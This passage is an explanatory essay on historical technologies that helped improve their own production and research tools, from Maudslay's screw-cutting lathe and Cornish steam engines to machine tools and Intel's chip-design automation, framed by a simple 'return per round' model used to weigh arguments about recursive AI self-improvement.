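# Historical cases of technologies that improved their own research and production tools

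## What does it mean for a technology to improve its own tools?

Some technologies help people make or design the next version of the same technology. Machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal to shape, cut the parts of other machine tools. Engineers design computer chips on computers. Programmers use an existing compiler, a program that turns readable code into processor instructions, to translate the code of a new compiler. Economists and AI researchers are interested in whether improvement dies out, continues, or speeds up when a tool gets better at producing its own successor.

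A screw-cutting lathe is a simple case. A lathe spins a piece of metal or wood while a cutting tool presses against it. To cut a thread, the tool must also move along the piece at a steady rate. In the lathe that the London engineer Henry Maudslay built around 1800, a long threaded rod called the lead screw moved the tool. Gears linked the lead screw to the spinning piece, so each turn of the piece moved the tool a fixed distance. Before this, craftsmen made threads crudely by hand, according to the Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*.

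Maudslay needed an accurate screw in order to cut another. He made a separate tool with a slanted knife that cut its own path around a blank of hardwood or soft metal. The Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* explains that these soft screws served as temporary lead screws in the lathe, which used them to cut permanent lead screws in harder steel. Those steel screws could then guide the cutting of screws for further lathes.

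The lathe did not make its successors more accurate by itself, though. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, notes that Maudslay's lathe could pass on to the work only the accuracy its maker had built into it. According to a later patent he quotes, by Charles Vander Woerd, a former superintendent of the Waltham Watch Company, the causes of imperfections in new lead screws include temperature changes, the springing of the metal, and faults in the guiding lead screw. A copy therefore inherits its master's errors and adds some of its own. For the next lathe to be better, somebody had to introduce an improvement that copying could not supply, as Maudslay did with his thread-originating tool. The lathe then spread that improvement to every screw it cut.

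### Terms

In a feedback loop, a technology's output is used to make or design its next version. For example, a lead screw made on one lathe becomes part of another.

A production tool, such as Maudslay's lathe, makes copies of something people have already designed. A research tool helps people find or design something not yet known, as when an engineer uses a simulation program to compare engines that nobody has built. A computer can be either, depending on the job. A better production tool makes copies cheaper or more exact, while a better research tool may lead to a new design, and these improvements can affect later progress quite differently.

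Judging whether a loop helps research requires a measure of what goes in and what comes out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), provides the usual measure. Research effort is the labour and other resources that go into research, measured as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A field that spends $50 million a year when such a worker earns $100,000 has a research effort of 500. Research productivity is the rate of technical progress divided by research effort. If 500 researchers once improved a product by 5% a year, and it now takes 1,000 for the same 5%, research productivity has halved.

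That separation matters because progress can stay steady while the research effort it requires changes greatly. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues found that by the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell even though chip designers' computers had become far better.

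### Four claims

People who say that a technology "improves itself" may mean any of these:

- The technology contributes to its own improvement.
- The technology does most of the work of improving itself.
- The loop keeps progress going, so that gains continue without fresh improvements from outside.
- The loop makes progress accelerate.

Contribution is a very weak condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark that it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths use hammers to forge hammers. Engineers sketch paper mills on paper, which creates a feedback loop, but nobody expects papermaking to take off as a result. Maudslay's lathe contributed to later lathes, but people designed them, and repeated copying without new ideas would have gradually reduced their accuracy. Contribution therefore doesn't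 imply that the technology does most of the work, or that the gains last or grow.

Doing most of the work of improving itself is a much stronger condition for a technology to meet, but it does not determine how fast progress will be either. A fully automatic laboratory could still slow drastically if each improvement took ten times the effort of the one before. A strong loop can also include people. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats human researchers as part of the system that improves. In his model, a process involving many people can pass on nearly all of its gains if they check and adopt new results efficiently, while a highly autonomous process can pass on very little if its results fail their tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a growing share of work done by AI does not, on its own, demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

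Acceleration needs the most care, because progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with the loop, such as more people joining the field. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives writing, printing and digital networks as ways of preserving and sharing knowledge that let more contributors work in parallel. Advances can then arrive more often even while each comparable advance takes more total work. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without added outside inputs such as more researchers, would count as evidence for the loop.

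### The return per round

The return per round, k, helps distinguish these claims. It is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round of the loop.

Suppose that engineers make a tool 10% better, and that k is 0.5. The better tool helps them to a further gain of 5% in the next round. That gain brings 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The gains shrink towards nothing and add up to 20%. (This adds the percentages without compounding them. With compounding the total comes to about 21%.)

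For any k below 1 there is a short formula. Write g for the first gain and S for the sum of all the gains:

S = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = g, and therefore

S = g / (1 − k).

If g is 10% and k is 0.5, this is 10% divided by 0.5, or 20%. The formula fails once k reaches 1, because the gains no longer shrink and their sum grows without limit.

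| k | Gains in the first five rounds (%) | Sum after ten rounds | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | just under 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 260% | no limit |

If k is above zero, the technology contributes to its own improvement. The loop sustains progress by itself only if k is at least 1, and accelerates it only if k is above 1. The calculation doesn't include the share of the work that machines do.

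A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. At k = 0.5, it doubles the total effect of every improvement that people bring in from outside. If they bring in 10% every round, total progress climbs towards 20% a round and stays there. This progress depends on the outside improvements and would fade within a few rounds if they stopped. An observer who saw the technology helping to build itself and advancing quickly year after year might miss this dependence and conclude that the loop was driving everything.

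This is why speed is poor evidence of a high k. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion using a close relative of k, the recursive reproduction number, which divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold is again 1. Heavy spending can produce fast progress even when the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 some time before anyone notices a speed-up. To tell these cases apart, he argues, one has to estimate both the strength of the feedback and the rate at which progress gets harder over successive development cycles.

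Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows the letter k from the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. There, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

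The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether gains grow from round to round, and for a given k, the length of a round determines how fast they grow. A lathe that takes months to build and a program that takes minutes to rebuild could have the same k but improve at very different speeds.

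Unlike the figures in the table, k can change, and diminishing returns and bottlenecks both tend to lower it. Diminishing returns means that each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last. A bottleneck is a step that the tool does not speed up and that therefore limits the gain of the whole process. If a design takes four weeks of drawing and six of testing, a tool that halves the drawing time saves two weeks out of ten. A tool that made drawing instantaneous would still leave six weeks of testing, and no further progress in drawing tools would shorten the job. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts for this sort of reason, because a loop can accelerate while the tool has easy work to do and slow down when the remaining work is in steps the tool does not speed up.

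### Good's argument and the search for precedents

Most of the present interest in k goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

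Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be, or at what cost. With k below 1, a chain of ever better machines levels off. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, but he gave little support for this. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing premise explicit, which is that a given increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent the explosion even after machines had taken over the research.

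Nobody can measure k for a machine that does not exist, so people on all sides have looked for precedents. Yudkowsky sets out three positions. The first is that k is well below 1, because most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so self-improvement dies out. The second is that k is about 1, as in the world economy, where inventors have reinvested their inventions for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. The third is that k is far above 1, based on human evolution, where large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection.

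He also raises an objection to the economic precedent, and it applies to every case from the lathe onwards. Farming, science and computers all produced gains that people could reinvest, but no one could reinvest them in a bigger or faster human brain. An AI might be able to make the equivalent investment in itself, in which case past loops would understate k for AI. I think the objection is fair, but it shows only that the old figures may not carry over, not what the new one would be.

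The disagreement is harder to follow because its main term, "recursive self-improvement", has several meanings. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase, and it has since been used for most of the claims above. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and then uses them, which is close to mere contribution. On similar grounds, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that it "may already be underway". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early usage meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve further. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)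 collects these and other definitions, including a "maximalist" one about autonomous design and a "prosaic" one about a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity, both from Jack Clark of Anthropic.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members soon found that they had to settle what the phrase covered. It could mean a process in which some steps still need people, or one in which people only supply hardware and approve proposals.

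Historical comparisons have the same difficulty. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the beginnings of Good's loop in researchers' use of AI, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups can agree that the tool contributes to its own improvement, but they disagree about the size of k. The older technologies have records long enough to give some idea of it.

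## How did steam engines and machine tools help to build better ones?

The steam engine's feedback loop began in 1712, when the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine that could pump water out of flooded mines. Drained mines yielded more coal for engine boilers and more ore to make metal for engine parts. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) describes a broader loop in which steam power let ironmasters make more iron, engine builders bought more of it, and new machine tools made iron more useful by cutting it to shape.

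A Newcomen engine wasted most of its coal. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The jet also cooled the cylinder, which had to be heated again for the next stroke. James Watt, who patented his improvement in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. In Newcomen's engines a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gaps around it, but in Watt's engine the water would have cooled the cylinder. So he needed a cylinder round and straight enough for the piston to fit closely all the way down.

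The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a new boring mill, a machine that cuts the inside of a casting to size. In older mills, the cutter sat on a long bar supported at only one end, so the bar sagged and the cutter followed the unevenness of the casting. Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Carlsson thinks Watt's engine would probably have failed without this mill. One of the first engines with a Wilkinson cylinder went to Wilkinson's own ironworks, where it helped make more iron by blowing air into a blast furnace.

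The improvement in boring came from gun-making, though. Wilkinson had learned to bore cannon accurately before he bored cylinders for Watt's steam engines.

### Why the most efficient engines came from Cornwall

Cheap coal could slow improvements in engine efficiency. A colliery had plenty of coal to burn, so its owners had little reason to pay for a more efficient engine. In the early nineteenth century, the largest gains in fuel efficiency came from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it had to come from Wales by sea.

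Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The table gives average duties from Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). The 1793 figure does not come from an authenticated report, but Pole saw no reason to doubt it.

| Year | Engines | Average duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Fifteen engines at Newcastle | 5.6 |
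| 1793 | Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 |
| 1821 | Cornish engines | 28 |
| 1844 | Cornish engines | over 50 |

The best Cornish engines passed 100 million by 1844. Between 1821 and 1844 the average rose by about 2.5% a year.

Using steam engines did not automatically lead to better ones. Watt's patent expired in 1800, freeing Cornish mine owners from his fees, but they neglected their engines for the next decade. In 1811, they began to sponsor a monthly report on the county's engines, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its compiler, the respected mine engineer Joel Lean. Each issue gave the engines' duty, technical details and operating procedures, so any engineer could see which designs performed best. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, finds that fuel efficiency improved much faster from the start of the reports until about 1846.

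The engines had pumped the same mines before 1811 without improving much, which suggests that the reports helped. But at about the same time, the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick introduced a pumping engine that used high-pressure steam, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement. In such an engine, a valve shuts off the steam early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way, which saves fuel. The idea didn't come from the reports, but they probably helped engineers find out how far they could take it.

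Engineers needed the data because they had no sound theory to guide their designs. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The reported duty of the best Cornish engines was already almost twice that. Engineers instead made small changes to existing designs and watched what happened, often for months, because some faults appeared only after long use. They therefore used information from working engines to design later ones, which was a loop of a kind, but it worked well only once people had agreed to publish the information.

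Nuvolari explains their willingness to share engine results by the way Cornish mining worked. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. Engineers took on one job at a time, and a good figure in the *Reporter* advertised their skill. Patents fell out of favour in Cornwall, whose share of British steam patents dropped from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers led the field. Coal was cheaper in Lancashire, and most mills there kept Watt's low-pressure design until the late 1840s. A reporting scheme modelled on Lean's began in Manchester in 1855 but attracted few engine users.

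After about 1846, the Cornish engineers found it harder to improve duty further, even though they still had the mines, the engines and the shared data.

### How much did steam add to growth?

Over the longer term, steam engines became more efficient at a fairly even pace. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives round figures for the coal an engine burned for each horsepower. Newcomen's engines used about 30 pounds, Watt's 12.5, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. (Crafts gives these as amounts per year, but they make sense only per hour.) Each step cut coal use by a factor of about 2.5. Efficiency improved by a little over 1% a year between Watt's engines (about 1775) and the mid-nineteenth-century ones (about 1850), and by under 2% a year from then until about 1905.

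Meanwhile, Britain's steam power grew sixtyfold, from about 160,000 horsepower in 1830 to some 9.7 million in 1910. Yet engine efficiency rose only slightly faster at the end of the century than at the beginning, even though engineers by then also had a theory of heat to work with. This suggests that having more steam power did not strongly speed up the improvement of steam engines.

Crafts also estimates what steam contributed to British economic growth, using growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Steam contributed by giving workers more engines and railways to work with, and by making each unit of steam power cheaper to provide. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. A saving of £3.9 on 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income. Over those forty years, cheaper steam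 power therefore added only about 0.05% a year to growth.

Steam's effect also came late. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Even with railways included, steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and never reached the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing and communications equipment added to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. An earlier version of Crafts's paper put the delay after Watt's invention at about 80 years, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts it at about 100.

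These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories that could move closer together because they no longer needed a river. Crafts judges that such benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps important afterwards, so counting them would raise the estimates mainly for the later period. A national average can also hide a strong effect in a few trades. Mines and cotton mills still had almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870, and the feedback loop in which engines helped to build better engines depended on mining. Steam may therefore have mattered more to engine building than to the economy as a whole. Even so, the estimates make it unlikely that there was a rapid take-off in which engines enriched the country, which then built far better engines.

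### How can a tool be more accurate than the one that made it?

Machine tools became much more accurate over successive generations because mechanics added some check that the older tool did not contain. Copying alone, as when Maudslay's lathe copied its lead screw, would have made the tools less accurate with each generation, a problem that steam engines did not have.

A long nut can reduce the effect of errors in a screw's thread. It touches many threads at once, so its position depends on their average error. When the errors of the threads are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a nut that grips 100 threads has about a tenth of the error of a single thread. A mechanic who moves a cutting tool with such a nut can make a screw that is smoother than the original. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the threads share, so if the whole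 thread is slightly too coarse, the copy will be too, unless somebody measures the error and corrects it.

The three-plate method does the same for flat surfaces. The mechanic coats one iron plate with a thin film of pigment and lays another against it. The pigment marks the high spots, which the mechanic scrapes down by hand. After many rounds, the two plates touch all over.

Two plates that touch all over need not be flat, because one may bulge in the middle while the other has a matching hollow. A third plate exposes the fault. Suppose that plate A bulges and that B and C both have hollows that fit it. B and C will then touch only at their edges, and the mechanic will see that something is wrong. In symbols, let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the three plates, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit only when the bulge in one equals the hollow in the other. If all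 three pairs fit, then

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c. The third then gives 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero. The mechanic must also try each pair of plates with one given a quarter turn, because three plates with the same twist would otherwise fit together perfectly.

This process uses nothing that is already flat. The scraper is an ordinary hand tool, and the accuracy comes from the comparisons and the mechanic's patience. Engineers usually associate the method with Joseph Whitworth, who joined Maudslay's London works in May 1825, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Sir Joseph Whitworth*. Maudslay's shop probably used some form of it earlier. The Whitworth Society's *Sir Joseph Whitworth* notes that Maudslay was among the first to see how much precise machines depended on truly flat surfaces.

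Navigators needed sextants with finely divided scales, which craftsmen had marked slowly by hand. In the 1770s Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, built a dividing engine to mark them. The sextant's scale lay on a large wheel with 2,160 teeth around its rim. Each full turn of a screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or a sixth of a degree. After each small movement, the operator drew a cutter across the scale to make the next mark.

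The gearing reduced the effect of the operator's errors. Stopping the screw a hundredth of a turn too late moved the wheel only a six-hundredth of a degree too far. The teeth still had to be even. The gaps between them must add up to exactly 360 degrees, so if some are too wide, others must be too narrow. Ramsden evened them out by running a cutter shaped like the screw around the rim again and again. He needed a good screw first, and the Whitworth Society credits him with the first satisfactory screw-cutting lathe, in 1770. An accurate screw helped him make an accurate wheel, which let less skilled workers mark accurate scales on many instruments.

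These methods made each generation of tools more accurate than the last, but they all required ideas and careful handwork. Machines did the most to make accurate work cheap. Once a workshop had one accurately flat surface, it could build a planing machine around it. The Science Museum's *Whitworth's self-acting screw feed reversing tool box planing machine* describes an 1842 model that cut a thin strip of metal in a straight line, then moved sideways and cut the next, until it had covered the whole surface. Engineers used such machines to build steam engines, textile machinery and other machine tools.

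According to Grace's Guide, Whitworth said in an 1856 address that the labour to make a square foot of cast iron flat with chisel and file had cost 12 shillings (144 pence) thirty years earlier. With a planing machine, it cost less than a penny, so the labour cost had fallen by a factor of more than 144. This figure excludes the price of the machine and the power to drive it, and Whitworth sold machine tools, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. The fall also came from replacing handwork with a machine, which could happen only once.

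Whitworth's second example shows how a very large saving in one operation became a much smaller one in a finished product. A piece of printing cloth that once cost at least 30 shillings and sixpence to make was by then selling for 3 shillings and ninepence, about an eighth as much. Flat surfaces had made better looms possible, but cloth makers also had to pay for cotton, workers and buildings.

### One industry with many customers

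*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963), offers the best-known explanation of why machine tools kept improving. Its central idea is "technological convergence". Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars have little in common for buyers, but making any of them requires turning, drilling, milling and grinding metal parts to exact sizes. Their makers therefore faced similar problems, such as how to hold a part steady, feed it past the cutter, and cut hard metal without ruining the tool.

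At first each manufacturer solved these problems in its own workshop. As more industries needed the same machines, the market grew large enough to support firms that made only machine tools, and cheaper rail transport helped them sell beyond their own districts. A specialist that solved a problem for a gunmaker could then sell the solution to a maker of sewing machines, so the machine tool industry accumulated solutions as it served new customers.

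Bicycles show how this worked. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first ones in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut, and the earliest English bicycles also came from a sewing-machine plant. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding machines could make the balls almost perfectly round and equal in size. New versions of the turret lathe, which carries several cutting tools on a revolving head, shaped wheel hubs, and locomotive builders later used them to make crankpins. After 1900 car makers became the machine-tool industry's largest customer, taking 25 to 30% of its output.

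*Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) is a good test of this account because it draws on patents and company records. The firm Thomson studied most closely, Brown & Sharpe of Rhode Island, fits the account well. It made sewing machines, and during the Civil War Frederick Howe, who ran a nearby rifle factory, asked its founder, Joseph Brown, to build turret lathes that both businesses could use. Howe also noticed that workers still made spiral-grooved twist drills by hand. At his request, Brown designed the universal milling machine to cut the grooves. Henry Leland, the head of the sewing-machine department, then persuaded Brown that a new grinding machine would sell widely. Leland went on to run the Cadillac car company, and another former employee, Charles Norton, developed heavier grinders for car factories. One of these grinders reportedly finished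 a crankshaft in 15 minutes, a job that had taken skilled workers five hours.

Patents also support Rosenberg's point about specialisation. Among American lathe patents whose likely use Thomson could trace, machine tool firms received 26% between 1846 and 1865 and 69% between 1910 and 1921. But firms that used lathes to make other products kept inventing them, and some of the most important changes came from outside the machine tool industry. Frederick Taylor developed high-speed steel at a steel company around 1900, and cutting tools made from it ran at twice the old speed. General Electric, a maker of motors, promoted electric drive, which removed the belts and shafts that had connected every machine in a workshop to one steam engine.

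Neither improvement gave its full benefit until engineers had redesigned the machines around it, which could take years. Krupp, the German steelmaker, introduced very hard carbide cutting tools in 1928, after wartime work on anti-tank shells. According to Carlsson (1983), in *The Microeconomics of Organization and Productivity Change*, American machine tools did not become strong and rigid enough to use carbide properly until 1939, partly because of the Depression.

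### How much of the gain came from the loop?

Machine tool makers bought from one another. Thomson found that in 1902 Brown & Sharpe sold 118 machine tools to 41 American firms in its own industry, only about 8% of its domestic sales. Most of its machines went to buyers who used them to make other things.

Suppose that machine tools account for a fifth of the cost of building a machine tool, and that wages, metal and power account for the rest. If tools become 10% cheaper, the next ones become 2% cheaper as a result, so the return per round, k, is 0.2. The total gain, g / (1 − k), is then 12.5% instead of 10%. The fifth is only illustrative, but the share must stay below 100% as long as builders pay for anything besides machines, so cheaper production alone gives a k below 1. Greater accuracy and better designs may have raised the true k, but Thomson's records don't show by how much.

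American inventors took out fewer than one lathe patent a year around 1840 and more than 90 a year around 1920, but the machinery industry also came to employ far more people. From the late 1840s to 1900, there were between 0.15 and 0.30 lathe patents a year for every thousand workers in the industry. In 1910 and 1920, there were only 0.10 to 0.12. Patents per worker are a poor measure of research productivity, because patents vary greatly in value and few of those workers were inventors. Still, these figures don't suggest that better machine tools made each worker more inventive.

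Carlsson concludes that between 1850 and 1900 demand from new industries changed machine tools more than new technical possibilities did, although both played a part. Demand from the car industry continued this pattern. After Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, his workshops could not supply parts fast enough, and toolmakers responded. One of them, E. P. Bullard, cut the time needed to make a flywheel from eighteen minutes to about one.

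Making more machine tools did not always speed up their improvement. With the First World War, American shipments of machine tools rose from less than $40 million in 1913 to over $200 million in 1917, but Carlsson reports that development slowed because firms were too busy expanding production. The same skilled people had to choose between building more machines and designing new ones.

Workers who moved between firms carried much of the knowledge. Thomson traced 106 prominent employees of Brown & Sharpe and found that nearly 70% moved to other firms. Together the 106 took out 872 patents after joining the company, which used only a fifth of them. In Britain, Maudslay's workshop had earlier spread knowledge in a similar way. Besides Whitworth, it trained Richard Roberts, an inventor of the planing machine, and James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer.

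Knowledge also spread in print and by word of mouth. American toolmakers published catalogues with drawings so detailed that, as an English observer remarked in 1900, a rival could have built the machines from them. Engineers compared results in trade journals and at meetings, and hundreds of visitors, including Joseph Brown, toured William Sellers's works in Philadelphia. Between 1900 and 1921 the four leading toolmaking states had 29% of the country's machinery workers but 44% of its lathe patents. This suggests that people learned to invent machine tools largely by working near those who made them, though Thomson cautions that his regional figures show only correlation.

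I therefore think the physical loop, in which tools cut the parts for other tools, was necessary but deserves a fairly small share of the credit. It let improvements that were hard to make spread cheaply. New customers decided which improvements were worth making, and mechanics who moved, talked and published came up with most of them.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, argues that Rosenberg's account fits computing well in markets where the main customers are themselves technologists, but badly in the commercial markets where computing has created most of its value. An engineer who buys a computer to design circuits, like a gunmaker who buys a milling machine, can describe the problem in technical terms that the supplier understands. Firms in commercial markets have to invent new ways of doing business as well as new machines, and a supplier's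 accumulated technical solutions cover only part of that work.

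## Did computers speed up the design of computers?

By 1958, IBM engineers were using computers to help design computers. *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams*, by Kloomok, Case and Graff, describes the company's "Design Mechanization System", a set of programs that ran on IBM's existing 700-series machines and helped engineers develop the new transistor-based 7000 series. Engineers now call such software electronic design automation (EDA).

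An engineer sketched a piece of circuitry on a form with room for 45 blocks, each standing for a small ready-made circuit. Clerks turned the sketch into codes for punched cards, a job they could learn in about a week without knowing anything about circuits. The computer copied the codes onto a magnetic tape that held the whole design, checked them against IBM's design rules, and printed a list of errors and a clean diagram. Other programs worked out short routes for the wires and listed the parts the factory would need.

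The programs took over records and repetitive steps. Engineers still decided how the machine should work, and they wrote the rules that the programs applied. IBM had the programs leave each block of a diagram where the engineer had drawn it, because an engineer would have had trouble following a rearranged version. Still, Kloomok and colleagues doubted that IBM could have taken on such a project without the programs, because routine work made up a growing share of the job. The programs also depended on people's earlier decision to use the same standard plug-in circuit cards in all the new machines, which allowed general rules to cover them.

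### How Intel automated its most painful tasks

The American chipmaker Intel introduced its first microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, in 1971. Over the next 22 years, the number of transistors (tiny switches) on its processors grew about 1,300-fold, doubling roughly every two years.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | How Intel designed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | Mostly by hand |
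| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | Mostly by hand, after a logic simulator failed |
| 286 | 1982 | 134,000 | From a program that described the chip's behaviour |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | With automatic layout of much of the control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | With automatic translation of control logic from description to layout |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | With mathematical checks of the hand-drawn circuits |

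Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, worried in 1965 that engineers might not be able to design complex chips quickly enough. Hiring alone could not have solved the problem, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and two colleagues at Intel. They recall that whenever a task became too painful, engineers devised a new method and a tool for it. The engineers started with the layout of the chip, then moved up to circuits and then logic. At each level they usually automated the checking before the design work, because checking was more painful.

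In the 1970s, Intel's engineers did most of their design work with pencil and paper. They also had a version of SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that calculates how the voltages in a circuit change over time. It could handle circuits of up to a few hundred transistors, far too few for a whole processor. A logic simulator is faster because it ignores exact voltages and treats each gate, a small circuit that performs one logical step, as either on or off. Intel wrote one in the mid-1970s, and the 8086 team tried it, but it failed because their design used clever arrangements of transistors that did not match the simulator's standard gates.

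For the 286, engineers first wrote a program, called a register-transfer level (RTL) description, that specified what the chip should do at each tick of its clock. RTL leaves out the delays within a tick, so a computer can simulate a large design. Other engineers make sure that the real circuits settle before the next tick. But people still had to turn the program into transistor diagrams by hand and check that the two behaved alike.

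The 386 team automated part of that translation. Intel had moved to CMOS circuits, which worked well with standard gates, so engineers could choose gates from a library of ready-made cells. One Berkeley program, Espresso, simplified the logic. Another, TimberWolf, placed the cells to keep the wires between them short.

TimberWolf used a method called simulated annealing. The program starts with some arrangement of cells and tries small random changes, such as swapping two of them. It keeps every change that shortens the wiring. It also keeps some changes that make the wiring longer, with probability

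e^(−d/T),

where d is the added length and T is a "temperature" that the program slowly lowers. When T equals d, the program accepts 37% of such changes. When T has fallen to a fifth of d, it accepts fewer than 1%. The bad swaps let it escape from arrangements that no single swap would improve, and as T falls it settles into a good one.

This takes many attempts. The 386 team ran the program on an IBM 3081 mainframe, which had enough spare computing time for them to try different settings repeatedly. Another program then fitted the cells into rows and ran the wires between them. Engineers still laid out the most regular or speed-critical parts by hand, including the data path, which carries and processes the numbers.

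Intel's 486 had over four times as many transistors as the 386 and borrowed less from earlier designs. About 100 people designed it, and Intel would have needed far more with the old methods. Engineers described the behaviour of the control logic in a new language, iHDL, which was precise enough for software to translate into gates, a process called logic synthesis. One program separated the parts that store values between clock ticks from the parts that calculate new ones. A Berkeley program called MIS simplified the calculations and turned them into a network of generic gates, which another step matched to cells in Intel's library. Placement and routing programs then produced the layout.

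Graduate students had written MIS as an experiment, so Intel took a considerable risk by relying on it. Many designers resisted because they didn't want to give up their own circuits for standard cells. People had to standardise their work before a computer could take it over, as they had at IBM.

Once control logic was automated, the data path, which engineers still drew by hand, became the bottleneck in the Pentium project. Layout designers had a new editing program but kept their old working methods. Some basic training and a few extra tools tripled their productivity within weeks. Another new program worked out the logic of each hand-drawn circuit and checked mathematically that it matched the RTL description, so the team no longer had to use simulation for this check.

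No such shortcut could show that the RTL description itself was right. The work of checking it grew faster than processor size. A rare error in the Pentium's division caused a business crisis for Intel. RTL simulation still took more than 80% of the design teams' computing resources when Gelsinger and colleagues wrote their history.

By then Intel was using its own products to design new ones. Late in the 486 project, the company moved its design work to local workstations, and engineers were keen to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. Intel also pooled its workstations around the world, so a team could run simulations on computers in offices where it was night. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the extra computing power with a very significant gain in productivity.

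Computers let a team design a chip several times as complex in about the same time. Work on Intel's 386 was under way in 1982 and the chip came out in 1985, while the 486 took from 1986 to 1989.

### The chip that would have cost $7.7 billion

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of the semiconductor industry's shared technology forecast, estimates that a chip for a hand-held organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design methods since 1993.

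The calculation is simple:

design cost = (gates in the chip ÷ gates one designer completes in a year) × yearly cost of a designer.

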